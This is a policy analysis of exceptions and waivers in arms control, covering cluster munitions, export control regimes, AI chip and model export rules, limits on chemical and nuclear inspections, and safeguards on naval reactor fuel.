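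Rejecting the protocol did not protect a stricter rule for the states that mattered most. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent by the end of 2018. It dropped the promise in 2017, and in 2023 it was sending older types to Ukraine. Had the protocol taken effect in 2012 or 2013 with the United States as a party, its longest possible transition period would have ended in 2024 or 2025. The protocol might not have stopped the first shipments to Ukraine, but it would have made the Turkish transfer much harder to approve.

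The opponents' best reply is that the protocol would probably not have restrained Russia, which Ukraine and dozens of other states say is violating the mines protocol. They could also expect the United States to withdraw or seek an extension once the transition ended. These are good reasons to think the protocol would have achieved less than its supporters claimed, but less convincing reasons to prefer no agreement, because the 2008 convention would have continued to bind its parties either way. The case for rejection depends on whether a permissive treaty would have weakened the stigma against cluster munitions more than it has since weakened without one.

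### The convention in 2026

The parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have kept its central promises. They have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Campaigners count 42 parties that had stocks to destroy, while the convention's draft review counts 41. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since the convention was adopted. This record covers the parties' own weapons but not their assistance to others, where the disputed conduct has occurred.

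Cluster munitions were used in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a party to the treaty. Mine Action Review thinks that Africa Corps, a Russian force that supports the Malian army, may have supplied them. It argues that Mali would be responsible even if Russian personnel fired them, because Mali remains answerable for foreign forces it contracts. The American reading of Article 21 would help Mali, because it treats "military cooperation" as allowing a non-party to store and use cluster munitions on a party's territory. That reading would cover Russia in Mali as much as the United States in Germany.

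States outside the convention have a worse record. Eighteen states still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, including China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In September 2025 Israel signed a contract to make them for the United States, five years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped (Mines Action Canada, *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination*, 2026). Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine.

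Membership has stalled at 112 parties, the number The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2023* (2023) recorded. Vanuatu joined in 2025, but Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 6 March that year, a few months before its neighbours gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention. According to Mines Action Canada, Lithuania cited national security and rising regional tension. It had no cluster munitions when it joined, so it had none to give up. Article 21 already allowed it to fight beside American or Polish forces that used them, but it left because it wanted the option of using them itself, which no interoperability clause could provide.

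Support among states outside the convention has also weakened at the United Nations. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-parties, voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution in favour of the convention. The United States, which had previously abstained, joined Russia in voting against the resolution.

The parties met in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026 for their five-yearly review. They agreed on an action plan that runs until 2032 and gives more weight to the environmental effects of clearing munitions from land, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) said the conference also condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. Cambodia, which says Thailand fired millions of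 submunitions into its territory, has not joined the convention.

The draft *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) expressed deep regret at Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions and concern that other states might follow. It also criticised new transfers of cluster munitions. But it did not mention Article 21, foreign stockpiles or transit, although campaigners had been asking the parties to settle those questions since 2010.

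## What do national discretion and special waivers do to export controls?

Weapons treaties mostly limit what a state does with its own arsenal, while export controls limit what it sells to others. Governments coordinate these controls mainly through four informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree on lists of goods and guidelines for selling them, but each government applies the lists through its own law and decides on each licence itself.

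States don't ratify export control guidelines, and no court enforces them. A government that wants to depart from them needs no reservation, because it can approve the sale anyway. Changing the guidelines is much harder because every member must agree. A member that wants more freedom can try to persuade the others to grant a waiver, as the United States did for India in 2008, or reinterpret the rules alone, as the United States did for large drones in 2020.

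### National discretion in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which each Western government could veto the others' sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's 42 members have no such veto. They agree on which goods to list and then control those goods "on the basis of national discretion", according to a description published by the World Trade Organization. The seller's government therefore makes the most important decision, whether a particular buyer gets the goods.

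Members' main duty to one another is to share information. They report certain licences they have refused, which the Wassenaar Arrangement describes as a way to draw attention to transfers that may undermine its aims. Another member may still sell the same item to the same buyer without the others' permission, though it must tell them afterwards if the item is one of the more sensitive dual-use goods. The missile regime has a stricter "no undercut" policy, described in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, under which partners agree to refuse an export that any other partner has refused. Without such a policy, a sale that one government refuses may simply go to a competitor.

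Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It would hardly have joined a group in which the United States could veto its arms sales, so national discretion was probably necessary to include one of the world's largest arms exporters. In return, the other members got Russia's agreement to common lists and some information about its sales, but almost no control over those sales.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, national discretion allowed nearly 40 governments to cut off exports of chips, aircraft parts and many other goods to Russia without its consent, even though many of them belonged to the same export control group as Russia. But Russia remained a member and kept its power to block additions to the group's control lists, which have changed little since the invasion.

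Like-minded members have responded by adopting new controls separately. In 2023 and 2024, governments including Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States restricted exports of technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. The American rules included an exception that lets exporters send these goods without a licence to countries with matching controls. Unusually, a country qualifies for this exception by adopting the rule. But the exception only works among governments that already want the controls, and a Wassenaar member that has not adopted them can still sell the same equipment to anyone.

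### The nuclear waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Except for sales to the five recognised nuclear powers, the group's guidelines have since 1992 restricted members' sales of reactors and fuel to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it could not meet that condition. In 2001 Russia stretched an exception meant for safety emergencies to ship fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, although almost every other member objected.

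In 2005 the United States and India agreed to open civilian nuclear trade, which required a change to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members, including China, adopted the change by consensus on 6 September 2008. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which opposed the waiver, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had spoken against it.

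The waiver appears in *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, a document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It lets members sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in civilian facilities that the IAEA inspects, and no longer requires India to open its military facilities to inspection. In return, it takes note of commitments that India had made "voluntarily".

| Commitment | Position before the deal | Record since |
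|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian from military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspection | Six power reactors inspected or due to be | 14 under inspection by 2014; eight stayed outside |
| Accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access | None | In force from 2014, in a much narrower form than most states accept |
| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it | Already Indian policy | No known transfer |
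| Match export controls to the suppliers' lists | Partly done | Joined the missile regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018 |
| Continue the moratorium on nuclear tests | In place since 1998 | No test |
| Work towards a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons | Already Indian policy | No treaty; India kept producing |

India was already doing what half of these commitments describe, so those commitments had little depth, in the terms that Downs and colleagues use. The waiver's gains were that eight more reactors came under inspection and that India, a major technology producer, applies the suppliers' lists.

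The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India put no limit on the country's weapons programme. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the text does not specify what would happen if India tested again. It provides for consultations under a paragraph of the group's guidelines that mentions nuclear explosions. But it applies "without prejudice to national positions", so each supplier would decide for itself whether to stop selling. American law would generally end US cooperation after a test, while Russia or France could continue.

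### What the supporters and critics expected

India's prime minister welcomed the waiver as the end of decades of isolation and recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" (Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). He also expected it to support economic growth. The Bush administration argued it would bring India into the nonproliferation mainstream. Critics disagreed, and the Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" that would do harm for decades.

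The waiver's economic benefits have been smaller than supporters hoped. Indian officials had talked of 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, but the country had less than 7,000 that year. Russia has been building more reactors at Kudankulam, but American companies have not completed one in India since the waiver, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Imported uranium mattered more, because it ended a fuel shortage that in 2008 was keeping India's reactors at about half their capacity.

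The critics' main argument is that those imports fuel India's power stations and so free its own uranium for bombs. By SIPRI's estimates, India's arsenal grew from 60–70 warheads in early 2009 to about 180 in early 2025. But Pakistan received no waiver, and its arsenal grew from about 60 to about 170 over the same period. A weapons programme also needs much less uranium than a fleet of power reactors, so India could probably have expanded its arsenal without the waiver by generating somewhat less electricity. The waiver made expansion easier, but it is hard to show that it changed the number of warheads.

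Critics have a better case on precedent. Before China joined the group in 2004, it told the members that it would finish a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan under an earlier contract. In October 2008, a month after the India waiver, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would build two more there. China said its old agreement covered these too, but the United States disagreed. China has since built two much larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began in December 2024. Inspectors have access to these reactors, but Pakistan, like India, keeps its military facilities closed to them, so the sales do not meet the group's condition.

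China never asked for a waiver. It had been supplying Pakistan since the early 1990s and might have built all of these reactors even if India had not been exempted. But the governments that objected had just exempted Pakistan's rival, which made their objections easy to dismiss. They also had no way to enforce the guidelines against a member that interpreted its past contracts broadly.

The group's consensus rule has kept the Indian exception from extending to full membership. China blocked India's application in 2016, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. India can therefore buy nuclear goods under the group's rules but has no vote on them.

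### Large drones and the missile regime

The United States went ahead with its exception for drones after failing to get consensus. The missile regime's 35 partners sort controlled goods into two categories. Category I includes complete missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Partners should apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports and approve them only on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They have more discretion over Category II exports, which are less sensitive.

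The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre thresholds date from a Pentagon working group in 1983. CSIS quotes a history of the negotiations that traces the weight to an estimate of the lightest nuclear weapon a new nuclear state might build. The distance was based on the Korean Peninsula, the smallest theatre where planners expected such missiles to appear. The founders excluded crewed aircraft, so the regime does not cover the F-16, even though it can carry much more than 500 kilograms much farther than 300 kilometres.

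A large surveillance drone such as the American Reaper meets both thresholds, so the regime treats it like a ballistic missile. From 2017 the United States asked its partners to move slower drones into Category II. It proposed a limit of 800 kilometres an hour, which is well above the Reaper's top speed and roughly the speed of a slow cruise missile. Breaking Defense reported that when this failed, the United States was expected to try 600 kilometres an hour. The American rule that later made the change, published on GovInfo, says the partners had not reached consensus and calls the step a "unilateral modification".

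On 24 July 2020, President Trump announced that the United States would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones flying below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II. These included the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Responsible Statecraft described the plan as a policy of "national discretion", although the regime already left each sale to the exporting government. The United States could have approved individual drone sales as rare occasions, but could not plausibly have justified a large export programme that way.

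Over the next five years, the American exception for selected slow drones grew to cover drones in general. President Biden kept the original exception, and in January 2025 his administration allowed more flexible case-by-case review of Category I military missiles, drones and space rockets for partners with strong export controls, according to CSIS. In September 2025 the second Trump administration decided to review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, in effect moving large drones into the founders' exclusion for piloted aircraft.

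### Who gained from the drone exception

The change helps buyers that the old presumption had excluded. Reuters (2025) named the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe, and said the change would allow a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s, the drone family that includes the Reaper, to proceed. The manufacturer has signed deals worth $12 billion for the newest version, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. That total overstates the effect of the exception, because the United States had already exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy under the old policy.

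American officials argued that the presumption of denial no longer protected anyone. Christopher Ford, the State Department official who led the work on the 2020 policy, wrote that slow drones posed no real threat of nuclear delivery. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, published on his website, New Paradigms Forum, also argues that the presumption had given the market to countries outside the regime, which sell with fewer conditions. One such country is China, which promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but never became a partner. According to press reports and outside experts, it exports Category I drones.

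Turkish competition fits the argument less well. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an American official told Reuters the 2025 policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China". But Türkiye is a partner in the regime, and its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, which puts it below the Category I threshold. Turkish companies won customers by building a cheap aircraft that the rules allowed them to sell, and American companies could have done the same.

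Critics worried more about the precedent than about the drones themselves. Some told The Washington Times (2020) that the administration was ignoring parts of an agreement it disliked instead of renegotiating them. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could legitimise doing the same for missiles with conventional warheads. The January 2025 policy moved partly in that direction but kept the presumption of denial. CSIS now wants a presumption of approval for close allies, covering both missiles and drones, and wants the United States to abandon the regime if its partners refuse.

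The State Department had hoped that other partners would adopt the American standard, but the regime has not written it into its guidelines, which still contained the old thresholds in September 2025. No partner left in protest, but the United States, the regime's most influential member, no longer applies the guidelines to one of the main products they cover. The presumption of denial may still restrain sales of ballistic and cruise missiles. The 2014 and 2018 RAND studies cited by the Congressional Research Service played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles.

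### The security exception in trade law

Export controls also need an exception to trade rules, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty of world trade, forbids most bans on exports. Article XXI lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns the arms trade or other supplies for armed forces, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

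The words "which it considers" make the clause at least partly self-judging. The United States has long argued that the clause is entirely self-judging, so a government wins simply by invoking it. No panel ruled on the question for about seventy years, largely because governments avoided bringing cases that might require a ruling.

Ukraine eventually brought one. In 2016 Russia restricted road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other countries. Russia invoked Article XXI and said the World Trade Organization's panel had no power to review its decision, and the United States supported Russia on that point. The panel disagreed in its report of April 2019, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Its reasoning had several steps:

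1. Whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact, which a panel can decide. So is whether the government took the measure during it.
2. A government chooses its own essential security interests, but it has to do so in good faith and state them clearly enough. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
3. A government also judges whether the measure is necessary. A panel asks only whether the measure could plausibly protect the interests it has named.

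Russia won the case. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were plausibly connected with it. The panel did not ask who had caused the emergency, so a country that had seized part of its neighbour's territory could rely on the resulting crisis to restrict that neighbour's trade.

Panels can still reject a weak claim under this test. In 2020 another panel accepted most of Saudi Arabia's security measures against Qatar, but not its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because the panel saw no plausible link between that failure and Saudi security. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency in international relations. The United States refused to accept those rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since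 December 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of judges. The rulings therefore never took effect. The 2019 decision narrowed the exception on paper, but a determined government can still decide for itself whether the exception applies.

China complained to the WTO about American controls on advanced chips in December 2022, and the complaint has not produced a ruling. If the case proceeded to one, the United States could invoke the WTO's security exception for military supplies, which covers goods that reach armed forces "directly or indirectly". That defence would be harder to make because the United States has made exceptions to its own controls and licensed the sale of some of the same chips.

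### Approved sales of AI chips

The American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, are not set by a supplier group, so the United States can grant exceptions without other countries' agreement. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor for training and running AI models. In January 2026 the government began to consider applications case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

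The United States also charges for the exception by collecting a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they pass through the country on their way from Taiwan to China. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the state that uses an exception bears its cost, but here the state that grants the exception collects the tariff, so it has a reason to approve more sales.

In practice, China limited the exception more than the United States did. In July 2026, the senior US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China wants its companies to use domestic chips and required its own import licences. The first deliveries followed in August, and most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs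 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so only Chinese approval was still needed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. The American exception may still have large effects, but its first year is a poor guide to them because the Chinese government refused most of the chips that the United States allowed.

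### Renting the chips instead

A less visible exception came from an official reading of the word "export". In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence. Cloud computing was a small business in 2009, and BIS did not design this reading for a contest over AI. By 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, was calling it one of the "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China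 Was Exploiting*, 2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the exception but does not end it. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that operate as a single network are counted together towards the threshold.

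Three exceptions remain, and each leaves a different gap:

- **Small customers.** A Chinese company could rent computing power below the threshold from several unconnected data centres. That would be of little use for training a leading model, which needs thousands of closely linked chips, but it could be enough to run one for customers.
- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts systems that choose what people see in online shops and on social media, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The same chips can train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customer is doing with them.
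- **American companies.** The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres owned by companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

The exception for recommendation systems resembles the permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it is harder to police because the number of chips a company has is a poor guide to how it uses them. A large social media company may need tens of thousands of chips for recommendations and could also use them for other computing. The American company exemption is easier to check because it depends on who owns the data centre. It also creates a paper trail, which the 2009 reading did not.

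### Published models

Governments have been less willing to restrict AI models than chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it. The rule exempted models whose developers had published their weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the regulation of November 2026 formally removed the control on weights along with several licence exceptions for chips.

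On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would require permission to install restricted models on computers abroad. It would exempt technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

Exempting published models makes practical sense because no export licence can recall a file that people around the world have downloaded. The exemption also suits China, whose companies make the best open models and gain influence when foreigners build on them. But it might let a developer escape the controls by publishing first. The ministry could close that gap by applying the simpler licence to new releases before they go online. The government would then decide which Chinese models the rest of the world may download. It is not yet clear from the draft how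 strictly the ministry would use that power. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies only have to register in advance.

The Chinese draft also leaves out remote use. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, as long as the model stayed on Chinese servers. Until November, Chinese companies could similarly rent access abroad to American chips they could not import.

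## Can inspectors verify a treaty when military sites or materials are exempt?

Inspectors usually have to enter a country to verify that it has given up a weapon, and many governments will admit them only if certain sites or materials are off limits. A government that wanted to cheat would do its banned work at those sites or with those materials, so an exemption from inspection can do more damage than an equally large exemption from the ban itself.

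Suppose a country has 100 sites where it could make a banned weapon, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the work at any site they can enter. If one site were exempt from inspection, a country that wanted to cheat would use that site, where the inspectors' chance is zero. Their overall chance would fall only slightly, to 89.1 per cent, if the country chose a site at random. By contrast, an exemption from the ban itself that let the country keep 1 per cent of its weapons would still leave the other 99 per cent banned and open to checks.

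Inspectors can usually still look for violations when a site is closed to them. Banned work needs materials, equipment and staff, which they can look for elsewhere, and satellites can watch the site. But a closed site also deprives an honest government of its best way to prove that it complies. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran about its declared nuclear facilities affected by the previous year's attacks. Without reports and access, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, though this was not a finding that it had (IAEA, 2026).

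### The American power to refuse a chemical inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and for "challenge inspections", which any member can request at any site in another member country. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist, explains in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the country under suspicion has no veto.

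Section 307 of the US Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The clause leaves that judgment to the president, and "may" sets a low bar. The only other limit is that the refusal must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons.

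The act also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, even though outside analysis is often their most convincing evidence. The OPCW's findings on tear gas in Ukraine, for example, relied on laboratories that neither side controlled.

A third provision exempts companies from routine reporting and inspection of mixtures with less than 10 per cent of a chemical on the convention's second list or less than 80 per cent of one on its third. The owner of a site may also refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a search warrant. For a challenge inspection, it has to show a judge probable cause to get one. The warrant rule is easier to defend than the president's veto, because the convention allows for constitutional limits on searches.

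Tucker reports that the Clinton administration accepted these terms in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the refusal power and the ban on exporting samples were meant to protect national security and trade secrets. Supporters replied that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the convention's basic premises, and that other countries might pass similar laws.

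No president has refused a challenge inspection, because no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The president's power to refuse also covers routine inspections, for which the record is less complete. The president must send Congress an annual report that describes disrupted or delayed inspections abroad, but the act does not expressly require a list of American refusals. There is no public sign that a president has used the power.

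India copied the American exemption in Section 4 of its *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, which lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against India's national security or "economic interests". India's clause covers fewer sites than the American one but allows more reasons for refusal. Like the United States, India does not seem to have used its exemption, and its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention reports that the country completed its weapons-related inspections on time. Tucker wrote in 2001 that Russia had also started taking steps to copy the American exemptions, though it is unclear whether it finished.

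Before Congress passed the act, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that other countries would refuse challenge inspections requested by the United States and refuse to let samples be analyzed abroad. The first prediction remains untested, though the power to refuse inspections is probably not the main reason. The United States publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but never requested an inspection there. Tucker suggests that it may have wanted to protect its intelligence or feared an Iranian request in return. China, India, Iran, Russia and two other members also argued that a state had to exhaust every form of consultation before requesting an inspection, which the convention does not require.

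Members have since relied on other kinds of mission, many of them at the invitation of the country concerned, as in Ukraine. These work well when a government wants inspectors to come, but are much less useful against a government with something to hide, the case challenge inspections were designed for. If Washington ever requested a challenge inspection, the other government could cite section 307.

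### The national security exclusion

The American exception to nuclear inspections looks similar but does far less harm. The NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this in 1967, according to the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The United States responded by offering to open its own civilian facilities to inspectors, and an agreement to do so took effect in 1980.

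After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite having a full safeguards agreement. Safeguards at the time concentrated on material and sites that governments had declared. In 1997 the IAEA therefore approved a model Additional Protocol to give inspectors wider access. The United States signed a version in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009.

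The American version keeps the whole model text but adds a national security exclusion in Article 1.b. The United States applies the protocol except where this would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places or information associated with them. The word "direct" narrows the exclusion a little, but the United States decides what qualifies.

Congress added further limits. U.S. law bars the government from giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) any information of direct national security significance about sites linked to the Defense or Energy departments. It also restricts wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect samples across a region to look for traces of secret nuclear work. Under 22 U.S.C. § 8152, the president must first report to Congress that the sampling would help the IAEA detect such work in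 a state without nuclear weapons and would not expose American secrets.

Outsiders cannot count how often the United States uses the exclusion, because it can leave a site out of its declarations and inspectors may never ask to visit. A clause like that would ruin verification in most countries, but it does almost no harm in the United States, which the NPT recognises as a nuclear power. Finding warheads at an American plant would not help inspectors judge whether the country was complying with the treaty.

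The protocol is therefore valuable as an example to other countries. In its findings in the U.S. Code, Congress calls American participation "completely voluntary" and says it is meant to show commitment and open American civilian sites to the same inspections that other countries face. Susan Burk made a similar case for the Bush administration in *U.S.-IAEA Additional Protocol* (2004), when she asked the Senate to approve the protocol.

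It is hard to tell how many governments the American example persuaded. More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force, but nearly 90 of them had one before the United States did. American diplomacy may have helped persuade those governments. The Senate probably would not have agreed to the U.S. protocol without the exclusion. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have still not accepted a protocol.

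The United States has also stopped insisting on the protocol in at least one important case. Its planned nuclear cooperation deal with Saudi Arabia does not include it, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory'* (2026). The head of the IAEA was satisfied with the inspections the deal provides, but critics point out that it would not stop Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium. A government deciding whether to accept the protocol will probably pay more attention to that deal than to what the United States allows at its own power stations.

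### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The third exception is available to states that have promised never to build nuclear weapons, so it carries the greatest risk. The NPT prohibits those states from making nuclear explosives but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as driving a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, sets out how a state can take material out of safeguards for such a use:

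1. The state tells the IAEA what the activity is. It confirms that the material is not subject to a promise of purely peaceful use, and that it will not go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are off.
2. The two sides agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop. They stop only while the material is in the military activity and resume when it returns to peaceful use.
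3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.

The agency has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, and should do so promptly. It does not approve the military activity or have a right to classified information about it.

No state has yet completed this procedure. Canada might have been the first, but it cancelled its plans for nuclear submarines in 1989. Important questions therefore remain open, above all when the "activity" begins. If it begins when a reactor is installed in a submarine, only the fuel on board is exempt from inspection. If it also includes making, moving and storing the fuel, a state could claim an exemption for all the buildings involved.

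Australia is now trying to answer these questions in practice. Under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it plans to acquire eight submarines powered by weapons-grade uranium, which it will receive inside sealed reactors. *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2026), a speech to the IAEA's board that September published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, said that Australia and the agency's staff had yet to agree on an arrangement. Once they agree, the arrangement will go to the board for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves unclear whether the board could reject it.

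China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the board's agenda and disputes that the transfers are legitimate. The partners reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the treaty allows transfers of uranium enriched to any level if it is not for weapons. They are probably right about the law, since paragraph 14 would have little purpose otherwise. Nobody outside the talks can yet judge whether the arrangement will let inspectors account for the fuel.

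Brazil is building its own submarine and plans to fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Its safeguards agreement with Argentina, the two countries' joint inspection agency and the IAEA provides for "special procedures" instead of paragraph 14. Brazil opened talks on these procedures in December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). The talks were still under way in 2025, when the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, welcomed the cooperation, and no agreement appears to have followed.

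South Korea has since joined them. President Trump agreed in October 2025 that it could have nuclear-powered submarines, and Seoul says it will build them by the mid-2030s (Dingwall 2026, *The U.S. ally getting nuclear submarines with no AUKUS deal*).

### How much uranium a submarine holds

The IAEA measures risk in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

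The contents of British and American submarine cores are secret, but outside experts commonly estimate that each holds about 500 kilograms of uranium. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, gives the enrichment of weapons-grade naval fuel as 93 to 97.3 per cent. At 93 per cent, a 500-kilogram core would hold 465 kilograms of uranium-235, or 18.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each.

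| Enrichment | Uranium-235 in one core | Significant quantities in one core | In eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 465 kg | 18.6 | about 149 |
| 97.3% | 486.5 kg | 19.5 | about 156 |

A single submarine would hold nearly twice as much uranium-235 as Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which alarmed governments around the world. In June 2025 that stock was about 441 kilograms and contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

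One significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, is about 5 per cent of the uranium-235 in a submarine's core and less than 1 per cent of the amount in eight cores, so even a slight error in a fleet's accounts could conceal that much. The IAEA normally aims to detect a diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within about a month, but the core of an American attack submarine stays in place for more than 30 years.

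These figures measure what is at stake, not how likely Australia is to divert the uranium. Australia would have to cut open a submarine and its reactor, then chemically extract the uranium from highly radioactive fuel. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme, and taking a submarine out of service for months would be hard to hide.

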